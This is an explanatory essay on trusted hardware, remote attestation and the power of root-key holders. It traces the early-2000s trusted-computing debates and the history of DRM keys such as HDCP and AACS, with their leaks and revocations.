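# Trusted hardware and remote attestation: what control of the root keys confers

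## What do root keys and remote attestation do?

Trusted hardware means chips that hold secret cryptographic keys which neither the machine's user nor its ordinary software can read. Unlike an ordinary chip, such a chip can prove to a remote party what software it is running, and it can refuse to run software that an approved signer has not authorised. Phones, Windows PCs and the servers of large cloud companies already contain trusted hardware, and recent proposals would use it to govern the chips that train and run AI models.

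Each such system has a root key at the top, a secret signing key whose matching public key the manufacturer builds into its chips or gives to the people who check the chips. The key holder is anyone who can use the secret key. This is normally the manufacturer, but it could also be a state that compels the manufacturer or a thief who has a copy.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

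Hashes can also record a sequence of events. Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing*, written for a Carnegie Mellon course, explains how the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in PCs, does this. The TPM has registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend them, by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ D)

where H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and D is the fingerprint of the code about to run. Suppose a register starts at 0 and the PC loads a start-up program with fingerprint D₁, then an operating system with fingerprint D₂. The register ends at H(H(0 ‖ D₁) ‖ D₂). Anyone who knows D₁ and D₂ can repeat the calculation and compare. Malware loaded in place of the operating system has already left its own fingerprint in the register, and to get back to the expected value it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen output, which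 is infeasible.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The secret key produces a signature on a message, and the public key lets anyone check that this secret key signed exactly this message. Microsoft describes the most common use in its guide to Windows 11 security. A publisher signs the hash of a program file, and Windows recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one before it lets the program run. A valid signature shows that somebody used the secret key, but not who used it or whether they had the right to, since a signature made with a stolen key is equally valid.

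A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describes the chain of certificates for a feature of AMD's server processors that shields a customer's virtual machine (a software-defined computer that can share a server with others) from the cloud company hosting it. AMD keeps its root key in dedicated secure hardware and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's device key. The chip derives its device key from secrets fused into the silicon during manufacture and the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it. A remote party therefore needs only AMD's public root key in advance. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a copy of that key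 rather than fetching it each time, since an attacker on the network could substitute a fake.

All this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. US agencies did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the discovery a day later but declined to name the algorithms. It is therefore unclear whether they include the signature schemes used with root keys.

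### One attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant verifier a signed report identifying its hardware and the software it is running. For example, a hospital that rents a virtual machine on an AMD server might act as the verifier to check the machine before sending it patient records.

1. The virtual machine starts. A separate security processor on the AMD chip hashes what the cloud company loads into it, page by page, including the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. The result is a single fingerprint, the measurement.
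2. The hospital sends a fresh random number, which cryptographers call a nonce.
3. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the security processor, which puts it in a report of about a kilobyte alongside the measurement, the firmware versions and the chip's identity, and signs the whole with the device key.
4. The hospital obtains the chip's certificate and checks each signature in the chain up to AMD's root key. It also consults AMD's list of revoked certificates.
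5. The hospital checks the signature on the report and then reads the contents. The nonce must be the one it sent, the measurement must appear on its list of approved software, the firmware must not be older than a minimum version, and debugging must be off.
6. If everything matches, the hospital sends the records.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, as Fredrikson points out, an attacker who had recorded one good report could keep presenting it, whatever software was then running. Even with a nonce, the attacker can let the genuine machine answer the challenge and then take over the connection. To prevent this, the machine generates a new key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the signed report. The hospital can then check that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.

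Engineers often divide the verifier's work between two parties. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses "verifier" only for the party that appraises the report and "relying party" for the one that acts on the result. On a company's Windows laptop, for example, a Microsoft cloud service can appraise the report while the employer's access system decides whether to admit the laptop. Unless the two disagree, it is simpler to treat them as one verifier, which checks an attestation and decides what to grant based on it.

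### Identity without merit

A successful attestation identifies the software for the hospital but doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen wrote that the hash lets people tell programs apart "without conveying any sort of value judgment". If someone has hidden a back door in the operating system, the chip measures it with the rest of the system and signs an accurate report. A program written in good faith but with an undiscovered flaw also passes attestation.

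On the AMD system, the report's measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at launch. It leaves out files the machine later opens from disk and code it downloads, and it does not change if an attacker breaks in after launch.

So the judgement lies in the approved list, which somebody has to write. To predict the right measurement, the hospital must be able to rebuild every component byte for byte, and a timestamp in one file can prevent a match. Birkholz and colleagues note that the known-good values typically come from a manufacturer. The AMD design also lets the verifier approve signers instead of fingerprints, so that it accepts any software a particular key has authorised. This saves a great deal of work, but whoever holds that key then makes the judgement. With closed-source software the verifier is in much the same position, since it can confirm which program is running but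 must rely on the vendor's account of what the program does.

### Reporting, refusing and sealing

In attestation, the chip only reports, and any consequence comes from the verifier. Verified boot, by contrast, lets the device itself block software during startup, without a remote party, because each stage runs only if an approved key has signed it. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, Apple's public key is stored in read-only memory built into the chip at the factory. The code in that memory checks Apple's signature on the next program, which in turn checks the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery state, and the user must connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

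On Windows PCs, Secure Boot blocks start-up code that lacks an acceptable signature, and Measured Boot records in the TPM a fingerprint of each start-up step, which a remote service can examine later.

Whether a device only warns about a corrupted system or refuses to start is a policy choice, and Android's policy has changed. According to Google's *Verified Boot*, early versions warned users but still let them start the phone, and from Android 7.0 the phone would not start in a compromised state. Proposals for AI chips now include operating licences, which are stricter than verified boot. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it a chip refuses some or all work. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for defeating malware that keeps control of a device by blocking restarts. A protected timer forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh, satisfactory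 attestation results.

Reporting can also work as remote enforcement. Schoen observed that the owner of an attesting PC can still change its software, but risks having other computers refuse to interact with it. If enough essential services require attestation, owners have little practical freedom to make such changes.

Sealed storage combines the two ideas. The TPM encrypts a small piece of data, usually a key that protects something larger, and ties it to particular register values. It will decrypt the data only when the registers hold those values again, that is, when the same software has started in the same order. Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* gives BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, as an example. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains that if a thief with physical access plants malicious code in the start-up sequence, the measurements change and the TPM does not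 release the disk key. Schoen's example was a private diary that opens only on its author's computer and only in the program that wrote it, so strangers could not read the file if a virus e-mailed it to them. Whoever seals the data chooses the software that can open it. With the diary, that person is the computer's owner, but the mechanism also allows someone else to make the choice.

### Three powers of a key holder

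A key holder can certify which devices are genuine. For example, an app developer who wants to know whether a customer's Android phone keeps its keys in secure hardware asks the phone for a certificate chain. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, if the chain ends in Google's root key and contains no revoked certificate, the key is in "hardware that Google believes to be secure". If the chain ends anywhere else, Google makes no claim either way. Other phone makers can set up their own root keys, but Google knows of none that has. A key holder can also exclude devices, because a phone with excellent secure hardware but no chain to Google's root key looks the same to the developer as a phone without secure hardware. Developers also have to keep their list of trusted root keys up to date. When Google began moving newer devices to a new root key in February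 2026, a developer who had not yet added it would have rejected genuine phones.

The second power is to authorise what software runs. To authorise an iPhone update, Apple's server receives the fingerprints of the software, a nonce and the phone's unique chip number, according to Apple's *Secure software updates*. If Apple currently permits that version, the server signs the fingerprints and the chip number together. The resulting permission works only on that phone, and no one can update the phone without contacting Apple.

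A key holder can also withhold or revoke approval. Apple can stop signing an old version of its operating system, after which iPhone owners can no longer install it. Apple has a good reason to do this, since attackers would otherwise move phones back to versions with known security holes, but it could do the same for any other reason. It doesn't need to act on individual phones, because its server only has to stop approving installations of that version.

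Revocation, the more active form, declares a key or device no longer trusted, so that verifiers reject it. Google maintains the revocation list for Android and sets its policy. It typically lists a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, though it may delay if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many devices the revocation would affect. Its newer system for issuing keys lets it revoke a single device. Attestation could hardly work without some power of this kind. Fredrikson notes that an attacker with one leaked TPM key can imitate a TPM and sign false reports at will, and a leaked root key would do far more damage.

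### Owner, verifier and key holder

In the simplest cases, nobody has reason to object to remote attestation. Fredrikson imagines a university that gives a lecturer a laptop and lets the student gradebook open only on an attested, university-issued machine. The university both owns the laptop and verifies it, and whoever certified the laptop's TPM has no stake in the grades. An organisation can also remove this outside party by vouching for its own devices with its own key, as Birkholz and colleagues describe.

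When the hospital rents a machine, the cloud company owns the server, the hospital verifies it, and a third party, AMD, holds the root key. The design is meant to protect the hospital's data from the server's owner. Asad and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that trust once spread over many parties now rests on one.

Attestation can also protect a manufacturer's secrets from the person who bought the device. In a standard use described by Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model and releases the key to the model only to a device that passes attestation. They include the customer among the attackers to keep out. Twenty years earlier, Schoen had objected that the design sometimes treated a computer's owner as "just another attacker", and he wanted a change that would give the owner the final say.

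The owner, verifier and key holder can therefore be three different parties with conflicting aims for the same machine. The signatures are valid regardless of which party is in the right. What can the key holder do to the other two, and what happens to them if the root key passes to someone they never agreed to trust?

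## Whom was trusted computing meant to protect?

The argument over whom trusted computing was meant to protect began before most people owned the hardware. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to agree on a standard security chip for PCs, which became the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) replaced the alliance in 2003. Microsoft also had its own, more ambitious project, codenamed Palladium, which became public in June 2002. It called for a similar chip and changes to the processor, keyboard and graphics hardware, so that a program could run in memory that not even Windows could read.

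Palladium grew out of copy protection. In an interview published by Microsoft (2002), John Manferdelli, the manager in charge, said that a few employees had been working on protecting online movies when they realised their ideas had much wider uses. He said Palladium would not require digital rights management (DRM, software that enforces a publisher's rules about what customers may do with a film or document), but he also recommended Palladium as a firmer base for DRM. Hettinga (2002), in *Palladium summary?*, forwarded Schoen's notes from a Microsoft briefing to a mailing list. As Schoen understood it, Peter Biddle, who had started the project, reasoned that "a blob is a blob", a blob being any string of bits. By this reasoning, keeping a patient's record private on an insurer's computer was the same technical problem as stopping a customer from copying a film, because in both cases one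 party's data sat on another party's machine. Much of the later dispute was about whether to welcome that equivalence.

### Anderson's case against the vendors

Anderson (2003), a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that the standard would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running. Disney, for example, could send a film only to machines that attest to an approved player. The player would take its rules from a server that its vendor controls, and those rules might limit the number of viewings or charge a dollar for each. Anderson conceded that a media player could already impose such rules, but said that trusted computing would stop customers from escaping them by tampering with the player.

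Anderson expected trusted computing to lock businesses in to their software. A law firm that wanted to drop Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. Anderson suggested that by 2008 the same firm might hold protected documents from a thousand clients, and would need a signed certificate from each client before it could move their files. In practice, it would stay with Office and pay what Microsoft asked. He cited economists' finding that a software company is worth about as much as its customers would have to spend to leave it. A company with a mature product therefore has a strong motive to make leaving expensive.

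Anderson also thought that creators would keep control of their files wherever they were stored, so that an application could delete them on instruction. He expected such deletion to begin with pirated music and then spread. Police would get an order to delete a child abuse image, then a litigant would get one to delete a libellous or leaked document, and eventually a dictator's secret police would erase everything a dissident had ever written on the system, including her tax return.

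In all these cases, the chips and programs would depend on certificates, blacklists and policy servers. Whoever controlled these, Anderson wrote, would acquire "a huge amount of power", as if everyone had to use the same bank or the same lawyer. Owners could switch the chip off, but they would then lose the keys to their own files. He told a symposium in Berlin that an American president in 2010 might have two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and another to turn off its PCs. He considered this only a slight exaggeration.

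Less of this followed from the hardware than Anderson implied. Deletion needs an application written to obey a blacklist, and neither the TCPA chip nor Palladium included such an application. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post defending the technology, called it a lie that the machines would delete unauthorised programs or refuse to run them. Schoen, who opposed the design, also considered this claim a misconception, since nothing in the specifications stopped anyone from running any operating system or program. But if a vendor wrote a deletion routine into its program and the owner removed the routine, the altered program would fail attestation.

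### What strangers can't see

Schoen approved of most of the proposed hardware. Isolated memory, a protected path from keyboard to screen and sealed storage all defend against real attacks. He objected to remote attestation as designed, because the report changes in the same way whether a virus or the owner has altered the software. Attestation therefore works equally well for software that protects an owner from intruders and software that protects the machine from its owner.

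Nobody at the other end of a connection had ever been able to tell what software a PC was running, and few owners noticed that this helped them. Some banks' websites demanded Internet Explorer, so customers with other browsers set them to impersonate it. Users of rival browsers got into Microsoft's MSN the same way when it briefly shut them out. The developers of Samba, a free file server, studied Microsoft's network protocol and wrote a replacement that Windows machines treat as another Windows machine. Schoen argued that this ignorance almost always works in the owner's favour, because a site that cannot check someone's software cannot reliably dictate it.

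Defenders replied that attestation is voluntary. An owner may decline to send a report, although she cannot send a false one. Schoen thought this gave her control only in the sense that a person controls a computer by being able to switch it off. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) warned Intel that even an opt-in system could reduce owners' choices. A bank or a dominant website can treat a missing report as a failed one. Unlimited Freedom had a better reply, that trusted computing would make possible some services that nobody would otherwise offer, so critics should not assume that the same services would exist without the conditions. That is a fair point about new services, but it does little for a bank customer who already has online banking and stands to lose her choice of browser.

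Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, added an economic argument that doesn't assume bad intent. Somebody has to examine a configuration before a verifier can approve it, which might cost millions of dollars where the security demands are high. Verifiers will start with the most common systems and may never get to the rare ones, which then become rarer. Samba's developers had been able to bear the whole cost of compatibility themselves. Under attestation, they would also need the companies with the least reason to approve Samba, Microsoft or those running Windows servers, to spend money on approving it.

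His example was Netrek, an old open-source multiplayer game. Its developers wanted outsiders to write compatible programs but also wanted to stop cheating, so the servers admitted only approved copies. Anyone could change the source code, but the developers had to approve the modified version before anyone could use it to play on those servers.

### Stallman's objection and Safford's reply

In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, rejected trusted computing entirely and renamed it "treacherous computing". He objected that the computer would contain signing and encryption keys hidden from its owner. He contrasted this with GPG, a free encryption program that decrypts a message into an ordinary file, which the recipient can copy or forward. Under trusted computing, she might be able to read the message on screen without ever getting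 such a file, so an employee who received an illegal order by e-mail could not usefully forward it to a reporter. Stallman accepted most of the benefits that supporters claimed, but thought they were minor and available by other means.

David Safford, an IBM researcher writing for himself, complained in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) that critics had lumped together the TCPA chip, Palladium and DRM. He had checked his claims on the chip in his own machine. He wrote that it created private keys that never left it unencrypted, so no virus could steal them, and that it sealed an owner's data against a corrupted operating system. The chip only answered requests, so it could not take charge of a PC at startup, contrary to an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ. It held no lists of approved software or revoked serial numbers. Safford thought DRM "stupid", but condemning the chip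 for supporting it seemed to him like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

Safford was right about the chip. By August 2003, Anderson's FAQ described it as a passive monitor and said that the operating system would check the approved lists instead. Safford was also right about the benefits, since a key that malware cannot copy is valuable to its owner.

The comparison with encryption works less well for attestation. Encryption serves whoever has the key, but in attestation the chip signs for someone else's benefit and the owner cannot choose what it signs. Safford explained that each chip had an endorsement key, a kind of device key, and that a manufacturer could vouch for a chip to third parties if it had recorded the public half of that key. IBM had never recorded any because no customer had asked. His chip therefore posed so little threat to its owner partly because nobody had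 acted as key holder. IBM could have done so by recording the public keys at the factory, without changing the chip.

Safford also argued that a chip meant for DRM would have to resist physical attacks by its owner, and that this one did not. Schoen's notes on Palladium suggest that this weakness might matter less than it seems, because an attack on the hardware would probably open only that one machine, and the attacker could not publish it as a program for others to run. A commenter on Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) added that such attacks are expensive and might be illegal under American copyright law, and that people should not have to attack their own computers.

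### Owner override

Schoen proposed a remedy called owner override, an early form of which appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* describes how an owner who is physically present at the machine can tell the TPM to sign an attestation as if its registers held values she chose. The signature is genuine, so the verifier cannot distinguish this attestation from an ordinary one. Malware on the machine cannot use the feature because it cannot prove that it is a person at the keyboard. Schoen later suggested giving owners the signing key itself, which would have much the same effect.

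An attestation would then mean that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge. That would be enough for a bank and a customer who both want to detect a virus. An employer could still rely on attestations from its own laptops, because it would have the owner's credentials and the employee would not. But a website that insists on a particular browser, or a film company that insists on a particular player, would get whatever answer the customer chose.

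A verifier who does not trust the owner loses the protection of attestation. In the example of the hospital and its rented virtual machine, the cloud company has staff in the building, so it can meet the rule about physical presence. It could load altered software, have the chip sign the expected measurement, and receive the patient records. The hospital would be relying on the company's word, as it did before attestation existed. An employer that lets staff work on their own laptops is equally exposed. If a treaty restricted what a country could run in its data centres, an inspector who asked those machines for attestations would learn only what the country wanted to report.

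Schoen conceded that owner override would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers while distrusting their owners, and that it would do nothing about cheating in online games or in volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home. In 2003 he could regard these uses of attestation as interesting new applications that the public had never had and would not miss. Members of the TCG raised a more serious case, in which two companies are bound by a contract. If one company can override its attestations, it can break its commitments to the other unnoticed, so those commitments are worth less from the start.

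Unlimited Freedom went further and compared owner override to fixing certificates by letting anyone forge them. That overstates it, because only the owner could forge an attestation, and the many verifiers who trust the owner would still learn about intruders. The post's better criticism was that sealed storage also causes lock-in. A word processor can seal documents so that no other program will open them, without sending an attestation to anyone. Schoen had answered part of this by arguing that attestation stops people from substituting a more permissive program before they first obtain a protected file. But people don't obtain the documents they write themselves from anyone else, so his argument doesn't cover those documents, and overriding attestations would not unlock them.

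### One property, wanted and unwanted

The film company and the hospital both want the chip to provide an accurate report that the machine's owner cannot alter. Any chip that provides this report to one can also provide it to the other, because a signed measurement contains no information about whether the verifier is protecting patients or a business model. Privacy campaigners also have uses for such reports. Slashdot's *Interesting Uses for Trusted Computing* (2004) directed readers to a list of applications that included anonymous remailers, which forward e-mail without revealing the sender. Someone using a remailer would presumably like proof that its operator keeps no logs, which would be worthless if the operator could override it.

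The TCG tried to separate the uses through written principles. In a draft of its guidelines, it disapproved of coercing people into using the TPM but made an exception for businesses that needed to, such as a bank that might not stay solvent without attestation. Schoen pointed out that banks were managing without attestation, and that any aim can count as a security goal, including keeping competitors out. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) published a commentary that praised the finished document's candour but found no means of enforcement in it. The TCG treated preventing coercion as outside its scope, and it could not write conditions into a licence because it owned no patents on the technology.

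The commentary raised another problem, which also applies to owner override. The TCG uses "owner" to mean the party whose policy the machine enforces, and mobile phone networks had commercial reasons to claim that role and leave the customer as a mere "user". If they did, the network would control the override.

Schoen's 2004 comments also suggest two technical ways to keep some of the distrustful uses, and both deserve more attention than they got. One was to let only named parties verify a given machine, after a deliberate arrangement outside the network. Independent bodies, not the manufacturer, would issue the certificates. Two companies with a contract could make such an arrangement, but a website could not demand it of every visitor. Schoen had not worked out a mechanism.

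The other idea was to make attestations slow to check. The chip would add a secret random number to the register values before signing, and the verifier would have to find that number by trial. If it were 40 bits long, the search would take about 550 billion attempts on average. That would be tolerable for someone checking a few machines but impractical for a service with millions of customers. Schoen saw that a verifier could split the search among many computers, and proposed a different kind of puzzle that resists this. Either idea would suit a treaty inspector better than owner override, since the inspector has a formal relationship with the inspected country and could put some effort into each check. Both ideas limit who can use a chip's attestations as evidence against its owner and how often, though the chip can still produce that evidence.

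### What shipped

IBM was selling ThinkPad laptops with a TPM by May 2002, and Windows 11 now requires one. The companies in the TCG resisted owner override, and it remained a proposal.

Most of Palladium did not ship. Microsoft renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003. *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004) reported that the company was reworking it after complaints from partners and customers, but denied that it had killed it. Other software makers would have had to rebuild their programs to get the special protection. In April 2005 Microsoft told IT World Canada that it had postponed most of the plan, and that the next version of Windows would include only support for the TPM and secure startup, which protects the data on a lost laptop. Secure startup became BitLocker. Windows users thus received the part that Safford had defended, which is still the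 ordinary use of the chip. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) notes that the US Defense Department requires TPMs on certain devices to protect credentials and stored data.

Stallman changed his assessment twice. In 2015 he added a note to his essay saying that the TPM had been a total failure as a platform for DRM and that the existing chips were not dangerous. In 2022 he wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 did support attestation and that the threat had become real. But his example was a Google service that lets banking apps reject phones running modified versions of Android, which is weak evidence about the chip in a PC.

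Unlimited Freedom predicted in 2003 that attestation would arrive late, because it needed a worldwide system of certificates and revocations that nobody had built. The TCG had chosen not to name a single root and left the market to decide whose certificates to accept. The Stanford commentator wondered whether the market would end up with one root anyway. Android phones more or less have, and Google holds the key. Film and record companies meanwhile went ahead without the TPM, using their own keys.

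## What happened when media companies held the keys?

Digital rights management is the longest-running test of hiding keys in a device from the device's owner. A DVD or Blu-ray player contains decryption keys that its owner is not supposed to learn, and whoever issues those keys can set conditions on how the player behaves. Film companies have relied on such keys since the 1990s. Attackers have extracted them many times, but most owners are still subject to the conditions.

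### One secret behind every cable

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts video on the cable between devices such as a Blu-ray player and a television, and lets each device check that the other is licensed. In the first version, the licensing authority derived every device key from one master secret, a 40-by-40 table of numbers that served as a root key.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explained the scheme with four numbers per device instead of forty in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*. His example corresponds to this master table:

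| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| **2** | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| **4** | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Each device has a public rule that picks out some of the rows, and its secret device key is the sum of those rows. If a player's rule is "1 and 2", its key is (26, 19, 12, 7). If a television's rule is "2 and 4", its key is (13, 13, 22, 5). When someone connects them, they exchange rules, and each applies the other's rule to its own key. The player adds its second and fourth numbers, 19 + 7, and gets 26. The television adds its first and second, 13 + 13, and also gets 26. The results match because the table is symmetrical, so both devices have added up the same four entries. They then use this number to encrypt the film. An eavesdropper who sees only the rules can't work out the number, and a device with an invented key gets a different number,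 so it can't show the film.

The scheme is weak because it uses only addition. Each device key is the sum of some rows, so anyone with enough keys can solve for the whole table by ordinary algebra. In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that someone with the keys of about 40 devices could recover the master secret in a few seconds on a desktop computer. In their simulations, 40 randomly chosen devices were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were almost always enough. Attackers could get the keys by taking apart devices or software players, or they could buy them, since a licensed manufacturer paid $16,000 for 10,000 keys.

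HDCP's designers had limited themselves to 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design would need fewer than 30,000, and they recommended abandoning HDCP. Five years later, Felten noted in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that Hollywood's plans had not changed.

### Creating devices and rejecting them

The licensing authority could use the master secret to create a key for any device, real or invented, and other HDCP devices would accept it. It could also make them reject a legitimate device by adding it to a list of revoked devices. Film companies distribute these lists on new discs and in broadcasts, so a disc bought in a shop can make a player stop sending pictures to the buyer's own television.

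Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) lets the authority revoke a key if it turns up in more than one device, if it has been leaked or stolen, or if the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent government authority requires it. The manufacturer can object and go to arbitration. The authority also promises not to revoke devices merely because their maker broke the contract or because outsiders have broken HDCP in general. These limits are real but contractual, so a revocation list that breached them would still work. They also protect the manufacturer, and the person who bought the television isn't a party to the agreement.

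A thief with only the master secret would have less power than the authority. A reader of Hackaday (2010), citing the specification, pointed out that a separate key signs the revocation lists. But the thief could copy a legitimate television's key into other devices, and duplicate keys are grounds for revocation. The authority would then revoke the legitimate television's key because of the thief's copies.

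### Life after the master key

In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key online. Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to TechSpot's *Leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal*. Revocation didn't help, because anyone could now generate new keys that were not on any revocation list. Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP was "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned".

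Even so, he expected little to change for consumers, since mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences. Intel expected the same of its several hundred licensees, and said it had legal remedies against anyone who sold a device exploiting the leak. Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* (2015) reported that a pirate would also have to manufacture a chip, because software alone would not be enough.

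Version 2 of HDCP dropped the master table. *Reposted* (2012), a cryptographer's blog post about the new protocol, describes certificates signed by the licensing authority, which is the more conventional arrangement with a root key. According to Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016), every device in the chain connected to an ultra-high-definition television had to support version 2.2, so some owners had to buy a new audio receiver to replace one that still worked. By then, attackers had also got around the new version.

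### Revoking keys on Blu-ray

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts Blu-ray discs and once encrypted HD DVDs, assumed that keys would leak. Princeton CITP's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* explains that the older DVD system had so few player identities that blacklisting one would have disabled a great many machines. AACS can give each player its own set of keys. When a set leaks, film companies encrypt new discs so that those keys can't open them, while old discs still play.

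The authority can also trace a key that an attacker keeps secret. Suppose the attacker uses the key to run a website that unlocks discs for other people. A post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series describes how the authority can send the site a fake disc header that only half of all players could decrypt, and see whether the site decrypts it. Each test roughly halves the number of suspects. The attacker can make this harder by limiting who may use the site.

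The system had its first real trial in 2007, after attackers extracted keys from software players for PCs, including Corel's WinDVD. One published key opened every existing disc. According to a later post in the Princeton CITP series, this was because film companies had used the same intermediate keys on all of them. In April the licensing body, AACS LA, announced that it had expired the affected players' keys and that owners could get new ones through an online update. Felten thought that blacklisting the players without an update would have hurt law-abiding customers too much. He explained in Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) that the response took months because manufacturers also had to restructure their software. Otherwise, attackers could have extracted the new keys with the same analysis.

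The studios gained very little from this. The first discs to reject the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, and customers who obtained them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But several days before the release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to handle the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from another player and held it back until the authority had revoked the others. The authority could revoke this key too, but its contracts required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice, which also gave attackers three months to use each new key. DVDBack23's *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (2007) reports that Richard Doherty, a Microsoft executive involved with AACS LA, said it could technically revoke a key overnight and that the delay protected consumers.

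Felten had argued in April that the value of revocation depended on how long attackers needed to extract the next key. If they needed only a few weeks, revoking the leaked keys would gain the authority little. SlySoft already had another key. Revocation did make published keys useless on new discs, so people who wanted to copy those discs had to depend on someone with an unpublished key.

Owners of the affected software had to install the update or lose the ability to play high-definition discs, as Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007) reported. The update was free and stand-alone players were unaffected, so most people were merely inconvenienced. But this inconvenience affected everyone with the software, including those who had never copied a film. Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times, quoted by EFF, called revocation "a blunt instrument" for this reason.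 EFF added that pirated copies contained no blacklists, so people who used them avoided the problem.

### When Intel dropped the enclave

Owners of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, the 4K successor to Blu-ray, lost more, although nobody revoked anything. To play these discs on a PC, licensed software needed Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a secure enclave, which is a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This made it suitable for hiding a film's keys from the PC's owner.

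Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors, starting with the eleventh generation, but kept it on server chips. CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, told customers that the newer processors could not play the discs and advised those who wanted to watch them to keep an older processor. Customers who already had the disc, a suitable drive and a paid-for copy of the software could therefore lose playback when they bought a newer PC.

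Computer owners lost playback because the licensed players accepted only one kind of protected hardware, and its only supplier stopped putting it in home computers. Owners had no say in either decision and couldn't legally substitute another component. Researchers have extracted keys from SGX enclaves, but the loss of playback didn't depend on that.

### The law behind the lock

That last restriction comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. It bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it separately bans making or selling tools for doing so. A customer who breaks the lock on a film she has bought can violate the first ban even if she never gives anyone a copy.

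The law can also make weak copy protection worth having. Felten argued in a 2006 post, reproduced in Freedom to Tinker's *Ed Talks in SANE*, that HDCP could hardly be meant to stop piracy, because capturing uncompressed high-definition video was then too expensive for pirates, and by the time it became cheap the master key would probably be public. He concluded that the encryption existed "only as a hook on which to hang lawsuits". Felten was inferring motives, but his conclusion fits what Intel said when the key leaked four years later.

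The law also discouraged people from examining copy protection. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer, found weaknesses in HDCP in 2001 but withheld them because of the DMCA. In a personal note on the presentation he and his colleagues gave, Scott Crosby described his own attack as a 20-minute application of 40-year-old mathematics and said he did not expect to analyse such schemes again unless the law changed. Felten's students discovered that copy-protected Sony music CDs were installing hidden software on customers' PCs, but legal worries kept his laboratory from disclosing this before others did, according to Techdirt's *DMCA As Censorship*.

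Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The current set runs from October 2024 to October 2027. It includes exemptions for using short film extracts in criticism and teaching, good-faith security research, unlocking phones, installing unapproved software on phones and smart televisions, and repairing vehicles and many consumer devices. None lets an ordinary owner copy a purchased film for convenience or play an Ultra HD disc on an unapproved PC. The exemptions also leave the ban on tools in place, so someone who is allowed to circumvent a protection may have no lawful seller to buy the tools from.

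Hardware designer Andrew Huang's company was developing a device to add text or other overlays to a television picture, which HDCP would prevent. With EFF's backing, he challenged section 1201 in court, as Hackaday's *Bunnie and EFF Sue US Goverment Over DMCA 1201* (2016) reported. In August 2024, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the provision as a whole violates free speech.

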